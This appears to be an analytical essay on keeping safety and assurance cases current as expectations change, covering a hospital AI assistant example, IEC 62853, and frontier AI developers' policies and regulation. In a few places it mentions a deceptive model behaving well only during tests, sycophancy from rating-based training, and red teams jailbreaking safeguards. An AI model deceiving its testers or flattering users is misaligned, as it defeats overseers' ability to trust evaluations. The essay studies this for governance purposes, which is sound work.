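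The expectation in the school-bus case was already part of Texas law, and only the software changed in 2025. The case therefore shows only that safety figures can miss an existing expectation. A change in expectations would be harder to detect. In the school-bus case, the expectation was clear, cameras recorded the violations and a police department could issue citations. A demand that patients have only begun to form has no clear statement, recorded violations or means of enforcement.

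### What could measure expectations?

To monitor the criteria, the hospital needs indicators for the side-claim that patients can rely on any assistant that meets them. It could draw these from complaints, incident reports, surveys, consultations and new rules, but each source can be misleading.

Complaints are easy to collect and often describe problems that nobody had listed. They come only from people who notice a failure, know where to report it and think reporting it is worth the trouble. Austin's bus drivers made no complaints while their cameras were recording violations. Herd and Heinemann count an absence of violations as evidence for a claim, which is reasonable when a monitor checks every frame, but an absence of complaints deserves much less weight. Complaints can also be given too much weight, because a small campaign can send 500 copies of one letter.

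**Incident reports** are more systematic, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as an incident. American companies that run driverless vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo's safety figures are based on those reports. A vehicle that passes a school bus without hitting anything may not have to be reported. Similarly, the hospital's form for missed emergencies won't capture a patient's objection to having her call recorded.

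**Surveys** reach people who would never complain, but they cover only the questions the hospital thinks to ask. They can also record approval instead of need, as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings did.

Consultations invite people to raise their own concerns, but they attract those who have time to take part and money at stake. Everyone who voted on the American proposals for changed aircraft, for example, came from the aerospace industry. A patient who works nights is unlikely to comment on a draft threshold.

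**New rules** are the easiest to monitor because they have a text and a date. But they often arrive late. In 2024, for example, the FAA adopted a change that experts had recommended in 2001. A rule may also change when public opinion hasn't, as could happen if Britain relaxes its radiation objective for people living near nuclear plants.

Combining these approaches would be better than using any one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital asks 200 callers every three months whether they would accept one wrong booking in 1,000, and reviews the criterion within 30 days if more than 10 per cent say no. In the first survey, 12 people (6 per cent) say no, which is below the threshold. But all 12 might be among the 15 callers who need dialysis, for whom a missed appointment is dangerous. The hospital would have to look at each group's answers separately, as it did for missed emergencies,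 and interview more people from the smaller groups.

This survey would still miss an expectation that has nothing to do with bookings. One way to catch such an expectation is to ask callers what else bothered them and count the answers that match no goal in the assurance case. A sudden increase in that count would be a leading indicator that the case lacks a branch. It wouldn't refute a particular claim, so a person would have to read the answers and decide what they meant.

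The hospital could also measure how quickly it responds to new expectations. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes "invalidation latency" as one test of whether accountability for AI systems survives change. Applied to expectations, it could mean the time from the first sign of a new demand to the day the hospital withdraws or revises the claim undermined by that demand. A process claim needs this kind of record. The clock should stop only when the system meets the expectation or leaves service, not when an update is installed, which is what Waymo's 56 days measured.

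### The cost of upkeep

This monitoring creates work for whoever maintains the assurance case. Jaradat points out that the goals, assumptions and evidence in a safety case depend heavily on one another, so a seemingly minor change can have a major impact. Engineers have to trace what each change affects, and may have to repeat verification to obtain new evidence. Safety standards give little guidance on how to do this.

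De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) surveyed 97 practitioners for *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*. Most had worked on projects that needed to analyse how changes affected safety evidence. They usually did this manually, and the difficulty they mentioned most often was a lack of adequate tools. The survey is ten years old and concerns changes to safety evidence in general, so it doesn't show how much work a change in expectations creates. But more of the case depends on a new expectation than on a typical test report, because the expectation affects the top of the argument.

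AI systems add to the burden because they change more often, and not always at their owner's request. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice, so the owner can't freeze the version it assessed. If the supplier updates the model behind the appointment assistant every month, and the hospital needs six weeks to reassess its case, the case will never describe the assistant that patients are talking to.

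Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and software that would update the case after each round of design or testing. Such tools could greatly shorten the six weeks, since a computer can rerun scripted calls overnight and put the new results in the right places. They would help less when patients' expectations change, because somebody at the hospital then has to choose and defend a new criterion.

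Jaradat's approach limits how much needs redoing by recording in advance which parts of the system each part of the argument depends on. The hospital could extend this to expectations by noting which patient demand each test was meant to address. When a demand changed, the hospital would know which results to review. It could also ask the supplier to keep each version of the model available for a year, which would leave time to finish a reassessment before the next update.

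## Can agreement among stakeholders be verified instead?

Tracing each test to the demand behind it helps only if the hospital knows what its patients currently demand. The hospital could ask everyone concerned to agree on what the appointment assistant must do, instead of inferring patients' demands from surveys and complaints. An auditor could then verify the agreement by checking who took part, what they objected to, whether anyone still objects and whether the parties reopen it when something changes. The auditor would use minutes and letters as evidence and would not have to predict what patients will want next year.

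*Open systems dependability* (IEC 62853, 2018) takes roughly this approach. Engineers call a system dependable if it performs as and when required, and IEC wrote this standard for systems whose requirements keep changing.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

IEC defines an open system as one whose "boundaries, functions and structure change over time" and which different people see and describe differently. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Most large systems, including the hospital's assistant, are open to some degree. Patients see the assistant as a phone line, nurses see it as a source of urgent calls, and the supplier sees it as one of many products running on the same language model. Any of them can change part of the system, though none of them fully understands it.

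The standard grew out of DEOS, a Japanese research project on keeping such systems dependable. Kinoshita, Takeyama and colleagues, some of whom helped to draft the standard, recount in *開放系総合信頼性の標準化* (2019) that the Japanese committee proposed it in 2012 and IEC published it in June 2018. Committees normally write a standard after an industry has tried several solutions. This one came first, with little practical experience behind it, because the drafters thought organisations needed a common framework before they could discuss how much protection is enough.

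The IEC takes its definition of consensus from a general guide to standards work. Consensus is general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. An auditor can check much of this from records, but must use judgement to decide which groups are important and which issues are substantial.

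Seeking consensus can reconcile conflicting expectations, which testing can't do. No assistant can satisfy both the patients who want call recordings deleted within a month and those who want them kept for years. If the two groups talk and agree on six months, their expectations have changed, and the hospital can meet them.

IEC defines change accommodation as adapting a system to changes in its purpose, objectives, environment or actual performance when those changes require stakeholders to agree again. Replacing a broken server with an identical one is maintenance, but replacing the language model behind the assistant is probably change accommodation, because the assistant patients agreed to may now behave differently.

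IEC accepts much of the sceptic's argument about future expectations. It holds that changes in requirements "cannot be fully anticipated or specified in advance", so it doesn't require a complete list. It also holds that conforming to explicit agreements is not enough, since no agreement can cover every aspect of an open system. For example, a hospital's agreement with patients might not cover a burst pipe that closes a clinic, but staff who understand what the assistant is for would phone the patients anyway. According to IEC, any agreement is "always a provisional snapshot in need of continuous updating".

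An auditor who checked only whether the assistant complied with the agreement would therefore check too little. The standard focuses on the activities that produce, act on and replace agreements.

### The four process views

IEC groups these activities into four "process views". A process view introduces no new tasks. It collects tasks from a general standard on system life cycles, which describes 30 processes, and organises them around one concern:

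- **Consensus building** establishes and maintains a common understanding of the system, and explicit agreements about it, in terms that all the stakeholders understand.
- **Accountability achievement** sets out in advance what follows if somebody breaks an agreement, including who has to explain the failure and who owes a remedy to whom.
- **Failure response** keeps the service going as far as possible when something goes wrong and limits the damage.
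- **Change accommodation** keeps the system fit for its purpose as requirements, surroundings and the purpose itself change.

Suppose the hospital, its supplier and a patients' group agree that the assistant will get fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 wrong, and that anyone with a wrong booking will get a new appointment within a week. Then an update from the supplier causes hundreds of wrong bookings. In the failure response, the hospital hands the phones to its clerks and finds the cause. It uses what it learns for accountability, explaining the failure to patients and arranging the new appointments. To prevent a repetition, it also has to make a change, perhaps by requiring the supplier to give notice of updates. The old agreement did not mention updates, so the parties return to consensus building, and their new agreement becomes the basis for the other three activities.

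Expectations can also change without any failure. Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita (2022), in *総合信頼性ライフサイクルモデルOSD-LCMの概要*, develop the standard into a more detailed model of a system's life and separate breaches of an agreement from changes in need. Their example of a changed need is a phone app built for 4G networks. Once 5G spreads, people may have trouble using the app although it still does everything its makers agreed to. A breach triggers failure response, while a changed need leads directly to new consensus building. Waymo's school-bus violations would count as a breach, because stopping was already the law, and the patients' sudden demand for a safer shuttle would be a changed need.

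The model relies on people to notice changes that nobody listed beforehand. Software can recognise the kinds of failure and change that engineers have already described. When the data fit none of these descriptions, or look normal but seem odd to an operator, a person decides what has happened and takes responsibility for that decision. This is more realistic than hoping for a complete list of indicators. But an operator watching bookings may not notice that patients have started to worry about who listens to their calls.

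### What the dependability case argues

A dependability case is an assurance case whose main claim is about dependability. IEC's template for one has a branch for each process view. In its earlier case, the hospital argued that the assistant met criteria for matching, transfer and access. Using this template, the hospital would argue that it and its partners build consensus, account for failures, respond to them and accommodate change. The booking criteria would still matter, but as part of an agreement that the parties can replace.

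Takeyama and Kinoshita (2020) explain this shift in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They hold that the claim that a deployed system will keep performing as required is about the system's life cycle, not the system itself. That makes it a process claim. To make it checkable, the hospital would have to specify how quickly it will reopen an agreement.

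In the same collection, Matsubara and Bloomfield apply the failure-response part of the template to an imaginary delivery service with driverless vehicles. They turned each general outcome in the standard into a requirement for the service, then colour-coded each requirement by whether the service's specification met it. The exercise was useful as a design review and led them to add more than 20 specifications. But they could not settle on paper whether the response to failures is flexible enough or whether people continue to trust the service, and they left these goals largely to be assessed during operation.

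A new service can therefore have a complete plan for responding to failures but hardly any evidence that the plan works. That evidence accumulates only as failures occur. The same would apply to consensus building, since a hospital that has never had to reopen an agreement can't show that it is good at doing so.

### The Aspen study

*Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation* (Kuramitsu, 2016) reports one team's attempt to maintain an assurance case by stakeholder agreement for Aspen, a website where students do programming exercises. The two-year experiment was part of the DEOS project and ended before the IEC standard came out.

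Aspen had no regulator to review its assurance case, so Kuramitsu wanted people with competing interests to review one another's claims. A developer who saves money by cutting corners, for example, creates trouble for whoever has to run the software. He chose participants from four different institutions:

- He was the owner himself and coordinated the work.
- A programmer at a software firm was the developer.
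- A systems engineer with more than ten years' experience of running web services was the operator.
- A teacher who used Aspen in her classroom represented the users.

They wrote the case in Goal Structuring Notation, with a tool that recorded who had written each element. Anyone could attach a rebuttal (an objection to a claim or its evidence), and the group met to settle disagreements. If nobody objected to a claim, it counted as approved by everyone, and they all shared some responsibility if it turned out to be false. None of the participants had used assurance cases before. Kuramitsu gave them a lecture of about an hour on the notation and some simple argument patterns to copy.

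The case went through 40 revisions and grew from 4 elements to 134. The developer began with the claim that Aspen was dependable and divided it into claims about availability, data integrity and so on. Much of his evidence was other people's experience reports from the internet, and some goals had no evidence. The operator made nine rebuttals before the service began. One was that a disk could fail and destroy stored data. There was no time to redesign the storage, so the operator agreed to deal with the risk while running the service. This was useful because it made the operator explicitly responsible for a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed when the developer handed over the system.

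The group examined the operator's claims much less closely. It revised the development claims ten times before agreeing on them, but the operation claims only twice. Kuramitsu reports that he and the teacher trusted the operator because they knew too little about running servers to doubt him. Their only objections concerned help-desk support.

Then the server went down in the middle of a lesson. The operator suspected a bug in the software, and the developer did find some bugs that looked relevant. But when they reread the assurance case, they found the operator's claim that "the servers can scale out", meaning the service could add capacity as demand grew. The operator had never tested this under heavy traffic, and the system could not cope with 40 students connecting at once. Kuramitsu thinks that without the assurance case they would have fixed the wrong thing.

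The team later found a more fundamental mistake in a context element attached to the case's main goal. There, the team had assumed that 100 students would submit their work from home, and had estimated from this that at most five would connect at the same time. A class of only 40 produced 40 simultaneous connections, eight times the estimate. All the evidence in the case depended on the assumption, so the team had to recheck all of it.

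The teacher could not have judged the server settings, but she presumably knew that her students would all log in at the start of a lesson. She was already using Aspen in her classroom when Kuramitsu invited her to take part, so this expectation probably existed already and the case had missed it. A simple question about how her class would use the website might have exposed the mistake, which she instead had to find in a diagram about dependability.

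The case was more useful after the failure than before it. The teacher held the operator to the claim about capacity and demanded more servers. In the second year the team moved Aspen to Amazon's cloud service and replaced some of its own software with Moodle, a widely used teaching platform. According to Kuramitsu, these changes followed from risks recorded in the case, where newcomers could trace the reasons more easily than in old emails.

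It was also expensive. Participants always wanted more evidence from one another, but neither the developer nor the operator wanted to pay for it. Kuramitsu expected putting claims in writing to give the operator a strong incentive to avoid faulty ones, but found that the cost of collecting evidence outweighed that incentive. The penalty of sharing responsibility for unchallenged claims did push participants to look for mistakes in one another's work, although he concedes that it seems unrealistic.

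A single website can show that such a method is possible and reveal some ways it fails, but not that the method makes services more dependable, because Kuramitsu had no similar project without an assurance case to compare it with. He also designed the method, coordinated the experiment and judged the results. The worst a failure could do was ruin a lesson, so people may have been more willing to accept weak evidence than they would be with a medical device. But participants with more at stake might have hidden their mistakes instead of recording them.

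### When everyone agrees on something false

An auditor checking for consensus the day before Aspen's server failed would have found it. All the participants had been given an opportunity to object, and nobody was disputing the claim that the servers could scale out. The claim was false even though the process was sound. A group used to bad service could also agree on a standard lower than its members are entitled to expect.

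The standard addresses this through accountability. Kinoshita and colleagues (2019) argue that any assurance about a system is incomplete and that the assured property will normally fail sooner or later. They therefore base dependability ultimately on whether the people responsible then explain the cause and compensate those who lost out, under arrangements that everyone accepted beforehand. They assume that engineers will still do everything they can to prevent failures.

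This works well enough for a wrong booking, which a new appointment mostly puts right. It works much less well for a patient whose stroke the assistant missed, since neither an explanation nor money will restore her speech. The stakeholders also agreed to the remedy, so if they accepted the risk too easily, they may have done the same with the compensation.

Some committee members objected during drafting that the standard lacks the quantitative criteria of traditional failure analysis. The drafters replied that nobody knows how to quantify many of the relevant attributes, and that a qualitative method is better than none in those cases. They admit that not everyone is persuaded. The reply is fair for those attributes, but many others can be measured. A test with forty simulated students would have shown that Aspen's servers could not handle the load, whatever the participants had agreed.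 The hospital should likewise keep testing the assistant, and use consensus to decide what to test for.

### People who are not in the room

Consensus requires that no important group sustains its opposition, so it can be reached without hearing from groups that weren't invited. Anyone with an interest in a system counts as a stakeholder, but IEC's examples are people and organisations with a role in the system's life, such as users, developers, suppliers and regulators. A pedestrian who crosses the shuttle's route has an interest in its brakes but no such role.

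The standard makes some provision for outsiders. Its definition of accountability includes answering to society in general, and change accommodation allows a group that was left out to influence the next agreement. Both provisions can easily be overlooked in practice. One outcome in IEC's template is that "stakeholders and society in general" receive an account of how the organisation responded to a failure. When Matsubara and Bloomfield adapted this outcome to their delivery service, they narrowed the recipients to users, developers and maintainers, leaving out the people who share the pavement with the vehicles.

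Nakagawa, Yamaura and colleagues (2018), in *IEC 62853と「つながる世界の開発指針」*, acknowledge that the standard distinguishes only between stakeholders who are accountable and those who are not. They compare it with a Japanese guideline on connected devices, which also covers indirect and passive users, and suggest drawing on this in future versions for particular industries. Finer categories would help, but somebody still has to decide who belongs in them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats difficulty in identifying the people involved as a possible defeater for a hazard analysis. It recommends drawing clear boundaries around who is affected and agreeing them with qualified experts and those responsible for safety, but this gives people just outside the boundaries no say in where they are drawn.

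Some stakeholders are absent because nobody can yet identify them. In the model by Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita, the people who plan a system must guess what later stakeholders would think and approve the plan partly on their behalf. If they guess wrong, the project returns to the planning phase, and nobody treats this as a failure. This is sensible because people hide the need for changes when reopening a decision is embarrassing or costly.

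But in the same model, users have only a small part even after they join. In its example, a system for sharing electricity between groups of households, actual users join in the last of six phases. They give their opinions when the provider explains the service to them, but they take no part in building consensus or in development. By then the provider has designed and built the system, and changing it would be expensive. An auditor could confirm that the process had worked as planned even though the households had never agreed to anything.

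### Agreeing without understanding

The teacher in the Aspen study was present but could not evaluate the operator's claims. Because silence counted as approval, her lack of knowledge was treated as consent, and she became partly responsible for the result. Such a rule may encourage two engineers to read each other's claims carefully, but it is unfair to someone who could not find the flaw however carefully they read.

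IEC expects stakeholders to establish a "frame of reference", a shared set of conventions for describing the system, before they agree on anything else. It also calls for continual dialogue about dependability. These measures address misunderstandings over words, such as what "scale out" means, but they do not give a patient the expertise to judge a supplier's test results, or the time to acquire it.

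Even experts may lack the facts they need. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes a team that tried to write one assurance case for the navigation of an autonomous ferry. The team divided the problem into smaller modules instead, because a single case needed too many elements with too many dependencies and because the several parties responsible did not necessarily want to tell one another everything. Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita likewise recommend keeping the electricity project's early plans secret because the plans reveal the provider's business model. They want the parties to agree in advance on who may see confidential information after a failure, which should speed up repairs but doesn't help the people who had to consent before the failure without seeing that information.

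The hospital could do better at modest cost. It could pay for an independent engineer to advise the patients' group and let that engineer read the supplier's confidential tests. It could also check that patients understand the agreement by asking 20 members of the group, before anyone signs, to explain in their own words what the assistant may get wrong, how often, and what they will receive if it does. If 15 of them believe that the assistant never makes mistakes, the group's signatures will be very little evidence of consent.

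## How do frontier AI developers and their regulators handle changing expectations?

An engineer advising the hospital's patients might get to read the supplier's tests, but will probably never see most of the evidence from the company that trained the language model the supplier builds on. Only a few companies train the most capable models, called frontier models. These companies test for dangers much larger than a wrong booking, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They choose most of the test criteria and can revise them. Legislators have begun to make developers publish their criteria and follow them, but have mostly let the companies choose them.

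### Risk below a chosen threshold

A frontier AI safety case usually claims that, in a stated deployment, the risk from a model stays below a threshold its developer chose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical company whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant with safeguards adds at most an amount T of expected harm, which the company might measure in deaths or money per year.

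To estimate that harm, the company pays a red team, people who try to get round the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests, and it records how long they take. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, with and without the assistant. The expected harm per year is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The company calculates R for a world with the protected assistant and for a world without any assistant. The difference, called uplift, has to stay below T.

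Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year each spend 100 days trying to cause a disaster that would cost £1 billion. If 1 per cent succeed without the assistant, the expected harm is £100 million a year. An assistant without safeguards might raise the success rate to 5 per cent and the expected harm to £500 million. If getting round the safeguards takes 60 of the 100 days, attackers have 40 days left for the attack itself, and perhaps 2 per cent succeed. The expected harm is then £200 million, an uplift of £100 million over having no assistant.

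Risk can grow after release because far more people start looking for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The hypothetical company therefore keeps its red team working and lets it search black markets for new methods. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold T, the company has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. When Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards, the risk takes three months to pass T because attackers still need time to do their own work. They admit that the one-month limit is arbitrary and that the plan would be too slow for harms that take only days.

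The plan also assumes that T stays the same. Suppose that after such a collapse the uplift in the invented example rises by £50 million a month:

| Threshold T | Is today's uplift of £100 million below it? | Time from collapse to crossing T | Is one month quick enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250 million | Yes | 3 months | Yes |
| £130 million | Yes | About 18 days | No |
| £80 million | No | Already crossed | No |

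At £130 million, the assistant is still within its limit, but the company can no longer claim that it would correct a problem in time. To make that claim, it needs T to exceed today's uplift by at least a month's growth, so £150 million is the lowest threshold this case can support.

The red team's results would still be valid at any of these thresholds, so the company could quickly work out what a new threshold implied. But nobody in the example is responsible for noticing that people want a new threshold. Some other changes in expectations would require new tests. The example defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so if the public came to expect protection against well-funded groups, the company would need a more capable red team.

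Measuring uplift also makes the claim depend on other companies. If rivals released equally helpful assistants without safeguards, attackers could use those, and there would be more harm even without this company's assistant. The uplift would fall, so the company could meet T more easily even though everyone was in more danger.

Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right when the model is used to find weak points, but a developer shouldn't rely on such a model to tell an uplift of £120 million from a limit of £130 million.

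### Is the argument made too late?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. In much of the work on frontier AI, researchers instead test a finished model for dangerous behaviour to decide whether it is safe to release.

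They compare this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. A developer that just fails to find a problem at the end has a much weaker argument, and by then it has already spent the money and chosen the training data.

In their alternative, the developer first lists the hazards, removes those it can, reduces the risk from the rest and records what remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In their example, a model learns about weapons from its training data because nobody can remove all the information on them. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Training on human ratings can also make a model more sycophantic, so the risk owner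 has to accept that side effect or deal with it. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of sycophancy.

Feakins and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal, the argument addresses two hazards. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

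Feakins and colleagues criticise a 2024 paper, also led by Clymer, for concentrating on a "deployment window". The 2025 example best answers at least half of this criticism. It includes red-teaming throughout deployment and a deadline for corrections, and Clymer and colleagues conclude that a safety case is "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise mentions steps during development, though in little detail.

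The other half of the charge depends on the hazard. For misuse, the main concern is how much help an attacker can get, and a red team can measure that fairly directly without knowing how the developer trained the model. For deceptive alignment, a good test result is much weaker evidence, because a deceptive model might behave well only during tests, so evidence about training matters more. The 2025 example dismisses this possibility in a few lines, partly on the grounds that models did not seem able to deceive testers reliably enough. That claim was about the models of the time, and a developer would have to check it again for each new model.

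Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that practice has moved towards the critics. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided its argument about misaligned models (models with harmful aims of their own) into eight main claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with tests, and also with claims about its experience with earlier models and the specific training processes it used. Another is that it has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, which is the side-claim that any decomposition by hazard needs.

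Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how much risk is acceptable. They observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, and suggest that the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) principle eases this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to it, so the operator can never stop reducing the risk. Someone still has to set a tolerable probability. Feakins and colleagues think regulators, users and developers should do this together, but they do not describe how.

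### Who writes the criteria?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve that decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

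Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months. It must also separately analyze any public model that is significantly more capable and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Each regular report covers every model publicly available at the time, so the company assesses older models against its current thresholds at least twice a year. It must also review decisions made between reports to use new models internally, and say whether they still appear reasonable in light of new information.

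An independent reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This audit tests a process claim and explicitly does not focus on whether the outcomes were good. An outside review of the risk report is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic makes the first judgement itself, though the trust can request a review at any time.

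Google DeepMind and OpenAI have frameworks comparable to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" to decide when a model needs stronger protection, and its September 2025 framework calls for safety-case reviews before release once a model reaches certain levels. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. At both companies, as at Anthropic, the people who set the acceptance criteria work for the company that has to meet them.

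### When the developer moves the line

Anthropic's biggest revision concerned what happens if it can't meet its own standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate protections in time.

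Anthropic (2026) replaced this in February with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

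The argument has some force, but the old promise tied a failed criterion to a consequence, while most of the new policy requires disclosure instead. Anthropic still promises some protections unconditionally, such as those against help with known biological weapons. It promises to delay development and deployment only if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. This is weaker than a process claim, because someone relying on the policy can expect to learn that a model falls short but can't be sure that Anthropic will stop using it.

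Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed. One goal was to find jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic recorded this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can check a completed goal against its original wording, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

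Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed more often. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, and revised how to measure it in April and July 2026. Under the July version, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to make capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It wanted to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady or slowing trend might just continue.

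This is a reasonable definition of acceleration, but the threshold also helps determine when outside review is required. The recommended safeguards include defences against state-backed theft and malicious insiders, and an AI system that did most of a company's research would be worth stealing even if progress were slowing for another reason, such as a chip shortage. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define and suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might be sensible.

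METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision "on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. According to a safety document from the previous day, the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about where the company's research is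 going and the other is about a particular model. But the rule on outside review refers to models that have crossed the threshold, so a decision based on future models may not trigger it.

METR's unusual access let it reach an independent view, but readers can't fully check that view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement where the evidence was hardest to interpret.

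At the end of November, Anthropic went further than its policy seemed to require. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows such caution in any circumstances. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December, so the company chose to pause and was not following a new written rule about when it must stop.

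### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or sorting emergency patients, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies with the Act. An AI assistant that decides which hospital callers need urgent help might qualify as high-risk. Its provider would have to look for missed emergencies, but this duty would not require anyone to ask patients whether the limit on missed emergencies was still acceptable. Legislators can respond to changed expectations by passing new laws, and the European Commission can respond by adding uses to the high-risk list.

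Under the EU AI Act, systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline. Aviation's changed product rule is similar, but an old airliner met the rules of its day, whereas an old AI system may never have had to meet any rules written for AI. The Act originally set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Moving the cut-off as well would exempt more systems.

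Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. Those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, rather than an open-ended exemption. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks to society at large and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, requiring a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

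But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk from these models. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, developers define their own acceptance criteria and justify them to the Commission's AI Office. They must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. Public demand for a stricter limit could arguably count as such a reason, although new capabilities and accidents are more obvious ones.

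California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also builds on companies' own frameworks. A large frontier developer must publish one, follow it, review it at least once a year and report critical safety incidents. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, but a developer can still weaken a promise if it explains why.

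SB 53 defines a "catastrophic" risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Feakins and colleagues note that the 2024 paper led by Clymer set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its main policy and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. A model could therefore be acceptable under one of these standards but not another.

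Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. One is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Another is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but companies cooperate voluntarily, so there is no guarantee of access before release, or of any action when the institute and a company reach different conclusions.

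The committee thinks decisions about what risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This would correct the main weakness of the company frameworks, but the criteria might still not match what people want. The government also wants AI's economic benefits, just as it wants the nuclear power stations whose risks it regulates. The committee treats public trust as a condition for spreading AI through the economy, which could tempt a government to measure success by how many people use AI.

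### Which parts of aviation and nuclear practice are present?

By late 2026, developers and governments had adopted several parts of older safety practice, with large differences between companies and countries:

| Practice in aviation or nuclear power | Position in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A dated record of the criteria | Present at Anthropic, which publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes |
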